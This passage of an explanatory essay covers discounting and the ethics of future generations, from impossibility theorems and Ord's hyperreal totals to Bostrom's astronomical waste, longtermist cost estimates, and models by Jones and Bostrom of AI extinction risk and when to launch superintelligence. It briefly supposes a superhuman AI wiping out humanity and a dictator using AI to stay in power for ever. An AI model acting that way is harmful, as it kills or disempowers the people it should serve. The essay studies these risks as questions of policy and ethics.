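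As with the postponed splurge, the strict version of continuity treats a benefit that comes extremely late as almost the same as one that never comes. Someone with a positive δ can accept that, but someone who thinks that dates don't matter has no reason to, because they value a feast in a million years as much as one today. The condition therefore comes close to assuming what the theorem concludes. Diamond's result is stronger than the short argument because it needs only a weaker version of continuity, in which two streams are close only if they are close in all periods at once.

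In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity altogether and asked instead for a formula that gives each stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams. They proved that no such formula can satisfy both Pareto and equal treatment, even if each generation can have only two levels of welfare. Roughly, they showed that such a formula would create a separate gap on the number line for every real number between 0 and 1. Each gap would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are far more real numbers than fractions.

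Shiell reports that Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete rankings that satisfy Pareto and equal treatment. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that a selection exists without describing how to make it. Later results by Zame, Lauwers and Dubey, which Ord cites, show that every such ranking either is incomplete or depends on the axiom of choice. So a complete, impartial ranking exists, but nobody can write one down for a planner to use.

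All these theorems are about ranking every conceivable stream, but Chichilnisky and colleagues note that a planner who has to rank only some of them can often manage without discounting, as Ramsey did. Gaps in a ranking can also be harmless. In the version of Koopmans's model that counts welfare per head, every path that the planner cannot rank is infinitely worse than every path she can, so she can ignore the unranked paths. Koopmans himself seems to have had doubts about the lesson of his 1960 theorem. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* quotes Mitra, who describes him as "quite uncomfortable with the result".

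### Neither the present nor the future as dictator

In 1996 Graciela Chichilnisky proposed two conditions. The first rules out a dictatorship of the present. A criterion is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which nothing that happens could reverse the ranking. Exponential discounting violates this condition if there are limits to how good or bad a year can be. Suppose that δ = 1% and that welfare in any year lies between 0 and 10. If one plan leads another by 1 unit of discounted welfare over the first 700 years, whatever happens after that is worth too little to reverse the ranking.

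Her second condition, no dictatorship of the future, requires that events before some date not be irrelevant in the same way. A criterion that depends only on the level at which welfare eventually settles would fail this condition, because a million years of misery at the start would make no difference to the result.

To satisfy both conditions, she combined the two kinds of criterion:

$$V = (1-\varphi)\sum_{t} w(t)\,u(t) \;+\; \varphi \times (\text{long-run welfare}),$$

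where the weights $w(t)$ shrink over time, $u(t)$ is welfare in period $t$, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest that one could read φ as the probability that humanity never dies out. The formula ranks every pair of streams if welfare has limits. It does not treat people equally, because the discounted part gives someone born in 2200 less weight than someone born in 2100.

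A rule that combines a discounted part with a long-run part also often has no best plan. Suppose δ is 5%, and people can at any time make a single sacrifice of 30 units that raises welfare by 1 unit in every later year. In the discounted part, that permanent gain is worth 20 units, so making the sacrifice now loses 10. If people wait 50 years, the loss is worth less than 1 unit today, and if they wait 100 years, less than a tenth of a unit. The long-run part rises by the same amount whenever they do it. They should therefore make the sacrifice at some point, because otherwise they lose the long-run gain, but whatever date they choose, a later one would be better.

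Unlike Koopmans's planner, who keeps postponing the reward, Chichilnisky's keeps postponing the sacrifice. This failure is easier on people alive now, but it means that a criterion designed to give weight to the distant future can end up doing nothing for it.

### Uncertain endings and chosen endings

The splurge would be harmless if the future had an end, even at an unknown date. Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that asteroids, supervolcanoes or changes in the sun will eventually end human life whatever people do. They imagine an impartial benefactor who doesn't know which person she will be. She can have an equal chance of being each person only if the population is finite. With infinitely many people, equal chances would add up to zero if each were zero, and to more than one if each were positive.

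Instead, they give her the same chance of being each person, conditional on humanity surviving to that person's generation. This works if and only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If there are also limits on how good and how bad a life can be, every plan has a finite expected total, and the benefactor can rank all the plans. Nobody's welfare has less weight merely because it comes later.

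Whether this gets rid of the splurge depends on how fast the population grows and how high the risk of extinction is. In the example of the million people who each give up £1, the population doubles in 70 years. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, there is only about a 25% chance that anyone is left by then, so the expected number of people who get the money is half a million, and it isn't worth waiting. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the expected number is almost 1.9 million, and the splurge is worth postponing again. An endless delay is worthwhile only if the population grows faster than the chance of survival falls, but then the expected population is infinite and the method doesn't apply. Since a population on a finite planet has to stop growing eventually, it is more reasonable to require a finite expected population than the example suggests.

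In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, Nakano and Nishimura (2026) keep the one-person generations and logarithmic welfare of their earlier paper, but let the planner choose how long the future lasts. A life now adds to the total only if its welfare is above a critical level. A life below that level lowers the total, even if it is worth living for the person who has it. They set the critical level at 1 unit of consumption, where the logarithm is zero.

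If capital never grows and there are 150 units of it, the planner should share it equally among about 55 generations, who get 2.7 units each. Sharing it among 150 generations would reduce everyone to the critical level and the total to zero. Nakano and Nishimura call the decision to have no more generations "altruistic termination". It gives the planner a best plan that weights all generations equally, and the first generation gets a modest but decent share. Someone who thinks that every life worth living makes the world better will reject the critical level, and so will not have this reason to stop at about 55 generations.

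In a growing economy, the critical level does not help. Suppose capital grows by 5% from each generation to the next. A longer dynasty always has a higher total, so the planner never has a reason to end it. If there are 1,000 generations, the first consumes 0.16 units, and the first 38 live below the critical level so that later ones can be rich. As the number of generations grows without limit, the first generation's consumption falls to nothing, as in the earlier paper, or to the minimum for subsistence, which Nakano and Nishimura call the "ultimate sacrifice". This is the splurge problem again, because every longer dynasty is better than a shorter one, but the limit of these plans gives nobody anything.

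Their own equations show that this, like the very high saving rates, depends on a constant return to capital. If the return falls as capital accumulates, and capital wears out in a generation, the first generation of an endless dynasty should consume a share $1-\theta$ of output, where θ is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If θ is one third, that generation consumes two thirds of output. The planner has a definite plan that isn't harsh, even though the total can still be infinite.

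### Infinite numbers

Ord thinks the trouble with infinite totals comes from using a single infinity for all of them. He replaces it with the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers of different sizes. Roughly, a hyperreal number is an endless list of ordinary numbers, and Ord values a stream by the list of its running totals. For the stream 1, 1, 1, … the running totals are 1, 2, 3, … and he calls this infinite number ω. The stream 2, 2, 2, … is then worth 2ω, and 0, 1, 1, … is worth ω − 1.

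In the earlier table, the stream with the sacrifice is worth 3ω − 3 and the one without it is worth 2ω + 2. The difference is ω − 5, which is infinite. So the planner can say how much better the sacrifice is, whereas with the overtaking criterion she can say only that it is better.

Two lists represent the same hyperreal number if they agree in a "large" set of places. Any set that leaves out only finitely many places is large, but other cases have to be decided, such as whether the odd places or the even places form a large set. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals (ω + 1)/2 if the odd places do and −ω/2 if the even places do, so this choice determines whether a stream with these values is infinitely better or infinitely worse than a stream of zeros. A full set of such decisions would rank every pair of streams, but it depends on the axiom of choice and nobody can specify it. Ord prefers to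 treat a comparison as settled only if every way of making these decisions gives the same result, which produces the same ranking as the overtaking criterion.

The method keeps equal treatment only for finite rearrangements. Putting an empty period at the start of 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is worth ω less, even though the only change is that everyone lives one period later. Subtracting 1 unit from every period of the original stream gives the same result, which Pareto requires to be worse, so any rule that satisfies Pareto must penalise this delay. Ord accepts this penalty as necessary.

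Hyperreal numbers don't help with the splurge, because every date for the village feast already had an ordinary finite value, and none of those values is the largest. Ord says that his theory doesn't attempt to solve paradoxes of infinite choice. The theory satisfies Chichilnisky's condition against a dictatorship of the future, because a change in one early period always alters the total. But it doesn't protect the present, because a permanent gain of 1 unit is still worth more than any finite sacrifice.

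### Does a missing best plan mean that we must discount?

Koopmans thought a planner who weights welfare by population is forced to discount, and Arrow described Koopmans's argument against equal weights as "crushing". Discounting gives an answer in many of these cases. If the go player has a pure time preference of 1% a year, he should take lessons for about six and a half years and then play. With a rate of 0.1%, he should take lessons for almost eleven years first.

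But the lack of a best plan comes from the options, and it doesn't show that later welfare matters less. Suppose someone offers you as many extra days of healthy life as you like, provided that you name a number. No number is best, because you could always name a higher one. It would be strange to conclude that the thousandth day must be worth less than the tenth just so that there is a best number.

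The size of the discount makes the inference look worse. In Koopmans's model, the planner must discount each person's welfare at a rate at least as high as population growth. If demographers raised their growth forecast from 1% to 2%, the highest weight she could give a person alive in a century would fall from 0.37 to 0.14, even though only the expected number of other people had changed. The rate is chosen to make the sum converge, and it would be a coincidence if it also measured how much people matter.

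Discounting also affects decisions in which nothing is infinite. At δ = 1%, sparing one person a year of pain now counts as slightly better than sparing two people the same pain in 70 years, even if everyone knows that the world will end in 71 years. Ord objects to discounting for this reason, arguing that it would be rash to change our values about finite cases because we fear that they won't work in infinite ones.

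Someone could still discount because she wants a ranking that is complete, continuous and possible to write down. That is a reasonable thing to want, and the theorems show that she can't have it along with equal treatment. But she would then be choosing convenience over equal treatment, which doesn't show that later people count for less.

It is also unfair to blame equal weights for the generations who save for a splurge that never comes. An agent with equal weights ranks that outcome below holding the splurge at any date at all. What leads to it is the rule that one should never settle for a plan when a better one is available. A planner who picks a date, however arbitrary, and keeps to it does better than one who follows the rule. (An artificial agent that follows such a rule might wait for ever.)

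Giving up the rule does not help the people in period 1 who had to choose whether to lose 4 units, or 1,000, so that everyone after them could gain 1. They had only two options, and with equal weights the sacrifice was the better one. Anyone who thinks they may refuse to lose 1,000 units has to show that the gain is not permanent, that later welfare counts for less, or that people need not always do what is best.

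## Why does preventing extinction come to outweigh present welfare?

The argument from extinction risk requires only that people alive now can make a very large future slightly more likely. It does not depend on a high return on capital or an endless future.

### The cost of a second

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asked how many lives this energy could support, and so how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying its spread beyond Earth.

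He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about $10^{13}$ stars. Suppose ten billion people could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold $10^{23}$ people at once. If each lives for about a century, that makes $10^{23}$ lives per century, and a century has roughly three billion seconds. For every second of delay in settling the supercluster, therefore, more than ten trillion people who could have lived never will.

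Bostrom's other estimate is for simulated people. He drew on earlier work suggesting that a computer the size of a planet could get enough energy from its star for $10^{42}$ operations per second, and that a human brain performs at most about $10^{17}$. Each star could then run $10^{25}$ minds and the supercluster $10^{38}$, so each second of delay would lose about $10^{29}$ lives. Anyone who doubts that simulated minds would have welfare can use the first estimate, because ten trillion lives per second is enough for the argument.

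This delay prevents lives that would have existed if settlement had come earlier. Nobody dies because of it, but a total utilitarian counts the absence of those lives as a loss. At ten trillion lives a second, a delay of a thousandth of a second means the loss of more lives than there are people on Earth. So it seems she should put almost everything into speeding up technology, since few charities could do as much good as a project that brought settlement forward by even one second.

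### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom drew a different conclusion, because humanity might never settle the stars. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, would prevent every life that could have followed, whereas a delay would prevent only those that would have come first. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the value of the future as the area under a curve. Delay removes a thin slice from the start of that area, while extinction removes all the area that would have followed.

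Suppose that settlement would produce $v$ units of welfare a year for $T$ years, until the stars burn out, and that the chance of getting that far is $p$. The expected value is $pvT$. A delay of $D$ years that raises the chance by $\Delta p$ leaves this unchanged if

$$(p+\Delta p)\,v\,(T-D) = p\,v\,T, \quad\text{so}\quad D = \frac{\Delta p}{p+\Delta p}\,T.$$

If $T$ is a billion years and the delay raises the chance of success from 99% to 100%, then $D$ is ten million years. Bostrom describes this trade-off when he says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. If the chance rises from 50% to 51% instead, the one-point gain is worth a delay of almost twenty million years.

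The number of lives, $v$, cancels out. The exchange rate is the same whether a second of delay loses $10^{13}$ lives or $10^{29}$, because extinction would lose proportionally more too. The rate depends on how long the future could last. Reducing the risk by about one in a billion is worth a year of delay, so a total utilitarian should wait a year for almost any safety measure that works. Bostrom reduces the total utilitarian's whole duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

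### What the argument assumes

The exchange rate depends on four premises.

One assumption is that value adds up across people, including people who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom thinks the argument needs only some significant part of value to keep growing with the number of good lives. It would still work if, for instance, diversity also mattered and extra people added less and less of it. But some philosophers object more fundamentally to adding, holding that no number of small benefits to different people can outweigh a very large loss to one. Karri Heikkinen argues that such views conflict so deeply with longtermist conclusions that longtermists should argue against them instead of trying to accommodate them.

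The argument also assumes equal weighting, as do Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Bostrom says that the loss from delay would remain enormous with some discounting, but even modest discounting would greatly change his exchange rate between risk and delay. At δ = 1% a year, a one-year delay lowers the value of the future by 1%, so one percentage point of risk would be worth one year of delay instead of ten million.

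The argument also assumes that future lives would be good on the whole. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since people usually think that most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably do at least as well. If future lives would instead be bad on the whole, preventing extinction would make things worse.

Finally, people alive now must be able to reduce the risk, and their success must last, because surviving this century would gain much less if every later century were as dangerous. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the objection that, however important the distant future is, we can predict so little about it that our expected effects are mostly near-term.

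### The price of a life, now and later

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts a price on risk reduction, which Bostrom did not do, and this allows a direct comparison with helping people now. The collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) now includes the essay, but the figures below are from 2021.

Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which starts in about a hundred years. More precisely, they claim that in the most important decisions people face, such as how a society spends its money, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does most of its good then.

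They reply to worries about prediction with the idea of a persistent state, one in which the world tends to stay for a very long time once there. Extinction is one example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is another, if humanity can expect to last for a long time. An action that changes which of these states the world ends up in has effects that don't fade, even if nobody can predict the details of life in a million years. They add that society could pay for research into what would help, or invest money until a good opportunity appears. A critic therefore has to show that there is nothing useful to do now and that nobody is likely to discover anything later.

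Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of how many people the future will contain:

- The restricted estimate is $10^{14}$, or a hundred trillion. It assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century. A 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years would give the same expected number.
- The low estimate is $10^{18}$, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the solar system.
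- The main estimate is $10^{24}$. They believe that any reasonable figure is at least this high, because a 0.01% chance of settling the whole galaxy would already contribute $10^{32}$ lives.

These figures are averages, and very large possible populations dominate them. A 50% chance of no future people would only halve them.

The benchmark for helping people now is insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000. At that rate, $100 saves about 0.025 lives.

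Their calculation for pandemics starts from published estimates that put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. They leave out the method that gives the highest figure because they consider it flawed, and average the other two to get 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce this risk by 1%, a reduction of 1 in 2.2 million. Each $100 therefore lowers the risk by about $1.8 \times 10^{-16}$. With $10^{24}$ future people, each $100 is worth about 200 million lives in expectation.

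They suppose that artificial intelligence has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. They also estimate the value of searching for the remaining asteroids more than 10 km across. The table gives the lives, or the equivalent in value, that they expect $100 to save.

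| $100 spent on | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the main estimate, preventing pandemics does eight billion times as much good as bednets. If bednets became a thousand times cheaper, preventing pandemics would still do eight million times as much good. The calculation still counts the life of a child who would otherwise die of malaria as much as any other life. But no plausible change in how much we can do for such children would alter the ranking.

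The restricted estimate favours the far future less strongly. Bednets narrowly beat pandemic prevention and easily beat asteroid detection, so the case for the far future depends on AI safety, where the evidence is weakest. Surveys of experts put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%. The authors chose 0.1% to be cautious, but they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much safety work achieves. If $1 billion of safety work prevented only one catastrophe in a million instead of one in a hundred, $100 would save 0.01 lives in expectation instead of 100.

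The larger estimates depend instead on small chances of enormous populations. Whether a rational agent should base her decisions on such chances is a problem for expected value theory as much as for longtermism.

### What if only people who exist anyway count?

On the AI estimate, the spending is cost-effective even if only people alive today count. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all of them, about eight billion people. Lowering its probability by 0.001 percentage points would then save 80,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $1 billion, that is $12,500 per life. Bednets save about three times as many lives per dollar, but few government programmes in rich countries are nearly as cost-effective as either.

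We can test how much the priority on preventing extinction depends on the distant future by adopting a person-affecting view. On this view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then bad because it kills people, and the people who never come into existence lose nothing.

Bostrom worked through this case in 2003. If nobody alive will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each existing person. With about six billion people alive at the time, the total loss would be 240 billion years. He concluded that this would be a huge disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should care a lot about extinction, but would have to compare individual projects to decide where her money does the most good.

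Counting future people multiplies the number of lives at stake by 12,500 on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, and by more than a hundred trillion on their main one. These multipliers make preventing extinction more important than everything else, rather than just very important.

Bostrom added that medicine might learn to stop ageing, so that some people alive now live for an extremely long time. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. If extra years and mental abilities don't lose value as people get more of them, even a 1% chance could be worth an astronomical amount to people alive today. They would then have a strong reason to avoid extinction, but also to hurry, because the technology is useless to anyone who dies before it arrives. So while a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, someone who counts only existing people has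 to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

The far future may still matter on the person-affecting view. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the strong longtermism essay includes the reply that preventing extinction is only one way to affect the far future. If many future people will exist anyway, we can still try to improve their lives, for instance by preventing a dictator from using AI to stay in power for ever.

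### Catastrophes and ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending much more on catastrophic risks. They assess global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people, with the methods that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution.

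The calculation starts from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant risk. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, after a small adjustment for people who will die of other causes first. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

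They then describe a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and research on AI safety. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a US population of 330 million, that reduction would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

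Cost-benefit analysis also discounts later benefits. Shulman and Thornley apply the highest official rate, 7%, and assume that the whole cost comes now and the whole benefit comes in ten years. The benefit falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share of the benefit alone is worth $517 billion. So the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations don't count and the discount rate is one that defenders of equal weighting would reject.

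The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the risk they assume for the decade. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the package still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion, much less than the cost. Ord's figure for AI may also be too high for this purpose, since an existential catastrophe could permanently disempower humanity while killing far fewer than five billion people.

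The pandemic measures have firmer support because the case for them doesn't depend on estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had roughly one pandemic that bad per century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, more than these measures would cost.

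The package can pass an American cost-benefit test without being the best way to help people alive today. If it lowers the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is far less than the $7 million or more at which the US government values a citizen's life, but it is twenty times the cost of saving someone with bednets. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive now, and about nobody else, would buy bednets first.

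### How much risk is a richer life worth?

People can reduce the risk from AI by spending money or by going without some of AI's benefits. The economist Charles Jones has studied both.

In a 2024 model, summarised in slides by Jones (2025), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest risk worth accepting depends mainly on the curvature of the utility function, η. It is 33% when η is 1, but 2% or less when η is 2 or 3. Jones explains that people who already live well gain little from a fourth television and would benefit more from extra years to enjoy what they have.

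The risk people would accept to become richer depends heavily on η, the curvature of utility. Suppose they value a year of life today at six times what they consume in a year. With η = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year of life. Someone whose consumption rises fiftyfold would value each year at about 10 instead of 6, and might accept a large risk of death for that. With η = 2, the value of a year never rises above 7. Even unlimited wealth is then not worth a one-in-seven chance of death, and the acceptable risk is much smaller if people expect to get richer without AI anyway.

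But if AI would also cut death rates in half, Jones finds that an extinction risk of about 25% is acceptable even with η = 3. In his model it makes no difference whether people die of cancer or because of AI, so a technology that might kill everyone can still reduce each person's total risk of death.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger from AI comes within twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year on making AI safer, depending on how well the spending works. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he examines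 with a fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even when future generations get no weight. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes the risks Jones has in mind as someone using AI to make a deadly virus, or a superhuman AI wiping out humanity.

The best level of spending on safety is very sensitive to the assumptions. Klement, citing Jones's results in *preventing the terminator scenario*, puts it at about four times the American defence budget, which would be between 12% and 16% of GDP. It falls to 5.9% if safety measures remove a fifth of the risk instead of half. Giving weight to children and grandchildren raises it to 29.5%.

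If these figures are right, counting descendants roughly doubles the best level of spending, a much smaller effect than you might expect from the multipliers of 12,500 and more. One reason is that Klement's figure covers only children and grandchildren, who are few compared with everyone who might live in the next million years. Another is that spending usually has diminishing returns, so doubling the goal's value doesn't make it worthwhile to spend twice as much.

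### When should people alive now want superintelligence?

Bostrom returned to the person-affecting question more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when existing people should want someone to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die fairly soon without a medical breakthrough.

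In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average if nobody ever builds such an AI. If someone builds it and it is safe, it finds cures for disease and ageing, and everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. They can then expect to live for another 1,400 years. If it isn't safe, everyone dies at once. A launch with a risk $x$ of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

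$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the AI adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the limit is 33%.

The 97% follows from the assumptions, but most people would not accept the gamble. Under the rule, a coin flip between dying today and doubling one's remaining years is neither good nor bad, and Bostrom notes that few people would take that bet. His later versions of the model give each extra year less value than the one before, which makes longer delays worthwhile in many cases. The calculation also leaves out much that existing people care about, such as whether their children survive them and whether humanity goes on.

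Choosing when to launch is more realistic than choosing between launching now and never launching. If the risk today is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of one part in forty. But with a life expectancy of 40 years, about one person in forty dies during that year. The two effects almost cancel out, and the best delay Bostrom finds is only eight months.

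He also tests pure time preference. The table compares some of the best delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay, δ = 0 | Best delay, δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |

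Discounting makes people more cautious here, because the danger is close and most of the reward is centuries away. At δ = 3%, an expected 40 years of life is worth about 18 years of life now, and an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33. In the simple choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. (Bostrom finds that the effect can reverse if life after the launch would also be much better, because an impatient person wants that improvement to start soon.)

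Equal weights for all times can therefore support either safety or speed. A planner who counts everyone who might ever live will favour safety, because extinction would eliminate a billion years of future life. She will favour speed if she counts only people alive now, since any of them who die before the launch would miss a thousand years or more of life.

In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a planner who wants to maximise the total welfare of a billion-year future should wait about 160 years if nothing else threatens humanity. By then, another year of research lowers the risk by only one in a billion. Other dangers would shorten the delay. Ord's estimates of the existential risks from engineered pandemics and nuclear war come to about 3.1% per century together. If a successful launch would remove those dangers, the best delay is about 40 years. At the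 death rate in Bostrom's model, nearly two thirds of the people alive today would die during those 40 years, whereas the best delay for people alive today was eight months.

An earlier timing model, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, similarly finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

Bostrom says his analysis covers only one perspective and that other factors also affect which decision is best overall. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

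### Where present and future people disagree

Present and future people often want the same thing. If Shulman and Thornley's estimates are roughly right, Americans alive today would gain from $400 billion of spending on catastrophic risks, and everyone who might live after them would gain far more. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations.

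Someone who counts only the people alive now stops spending on preventing extinction when the last dollar buys them less than a dollar's worth of safety. Someone who also counts $10^{14}$ future people has 12,500 times as many lives at stake, so she continues until the last dollar buys present people less than a hundredth of a cent's worth. The spending between those two points is a net loss for people alive now.

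Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do in that range. It could pay researchers to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk, or build underground colonies whose residents live permanently isolated so that they could restart civilisation. To pay for this, it might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation could also delay cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democratic government could sustain such a policy, though one could still fund some refuges if voters were willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.

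The arguments for strong longtermism may not require going that far. Greaves and MacAskill's figures depend on how little the world was spending when they wrote. In 2020, the only major foundation that focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best projects for the far future. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, argues that the standard arguments support a minimal longtermism, which a small number of projects may satisfy, and leave open whether a more expansive version is also true. A planner who gives every time equal weight therefore has good reason to fund the cheapest ways of preventing extinction, but how much more she should take from people alive now depends on what the next project would achieve.

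## Does the chance of extinction work as a discount rate?

A sacrifice today can benefit later people only if humanity survives, so a planner who gives every time the same weight still has to multiply future welfare by the chance that humanity lasts that long. That chance shrinks over time. If it shrinks fast enough, the distant future might not overwhelm the present, even though the planner treats later people as mattering just as much.

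### Why survival looks like discounting

The hazard rate, $h$, is the yearly probability that humanity comes to an end, given that it has survived so far. If $h$ is constant, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. Let $u(t)$ be total welfare in year $t$ if humanity is still around, and count welfare after extinction as zero. With equal weights, expected welfare is then

$$\int_0^\infty \left[e^{-ht}\,u(t) + (1-e^{-ht})\times 0\right]dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\,u(t)\,dt.$$

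An impatient planner who is sure that humanity will last for ever and has a pure time preference of δ = $h$ maximises the same sum. The two planners therefore rank every pair of policies the same way, provided that no policy changes $h$.

Stern's δ of 0.1% a year is the best-known example. He rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds, but thought something might wipe out humanity whatever governments did about the climate. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century and an expected future of $1/h$ = 1,000 years. Welfare 500 years from now gets a weight of 0.61.

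Stern's 0.1% yearly risk of extinction is enough to weaken the argument from an endless horizon. With that risk, a permanent gain of 1 unit of welfare a year is worth 1,000 units in total, so people alive today have no reason to give up more than that for it. The risk does almost nothing to reduce the required saving rate, since Dasgupta's figure of 97.5% already includes it. To bring saving down to Britain's 15%, Arrow would have needed a discount rate of 3.1%, and a yearly extinction risk that high would leave humanity with a 5% chance of surviving the century.

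### A forecast about survival

New evidence about the risk of extinction can change the patient planner's discount rate but not the impatient planner's. Suppose that half the risk comes from one asteroid, and astronomers discover that it will miss. The patient planner, who discounts only for extinction, halves her rate and gives more weight to every later year. The impatient planner keeps the same rate because the discovery doesn't affect how much she prefers the present.

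If a person in 2030 and a person in 2230 are both certain to exist, pure time preference still favours the earlier one, but the risk of extinction gives no reason to.

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, extends Stern's reasoning to other events that would make a policy pointless. He allows a planner to discount for an event if it lies outside the model she uses to compare policies and if, once it has happened, everything afterwards is equally good whichever policy she chose. Extinction by asteroid usually meets both conditions when the choice is between two flood barriers. A shift in the river's course that left both barriers on dry land presumably would too. The weight on a future year is then roughly the probability that the policy still makes its intended difference.

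Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit objected that people should discount for probability rather than for time. Mintz-Woo calls this a false choice, because a planner who discounts for probability can end up with a positive rate. Much of this dispute is about words. A single yearly rate is a convenient way to record the chance of survival if that chance falls by the same percentage each year, but it will give the wrong answer if the chance follows some other pattern.

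Simon Caney's objection is more substantial. He thinks that, with climate change, it makes no difference whether a harm is certain or has an 85% chance of happening. A planner who maximises expected welfare can't agree, because she would then spend as much to prevent 85 expected deaths as to prevent 100. But Caney is mainly concerned with violations of human rights, and someone who thinks that rights forbid imposing some risks is no longer just maximising a weighted sum of welfare.

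### When nobody knows the risk

Nobody knows whether the yearly risk of extinction is 1% or 0.01%. Suppose a planner thinks that these are the only possibilities and that each is equally likely. Humanity can expect to last 100 years if the rate is 1% and 10,000 years if it is 0.01%, so its expected future is the average of the two, 5,050 years. Calculating from the average rate, 0.505%, would wrongly give 198 years.

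The table compares the planner's expectations with those of someone who uses the average rate throughout. The effective hazard rate is the extinction risk in a given year, conditional on reaching that year, averaged over both of the planner's possibilities.

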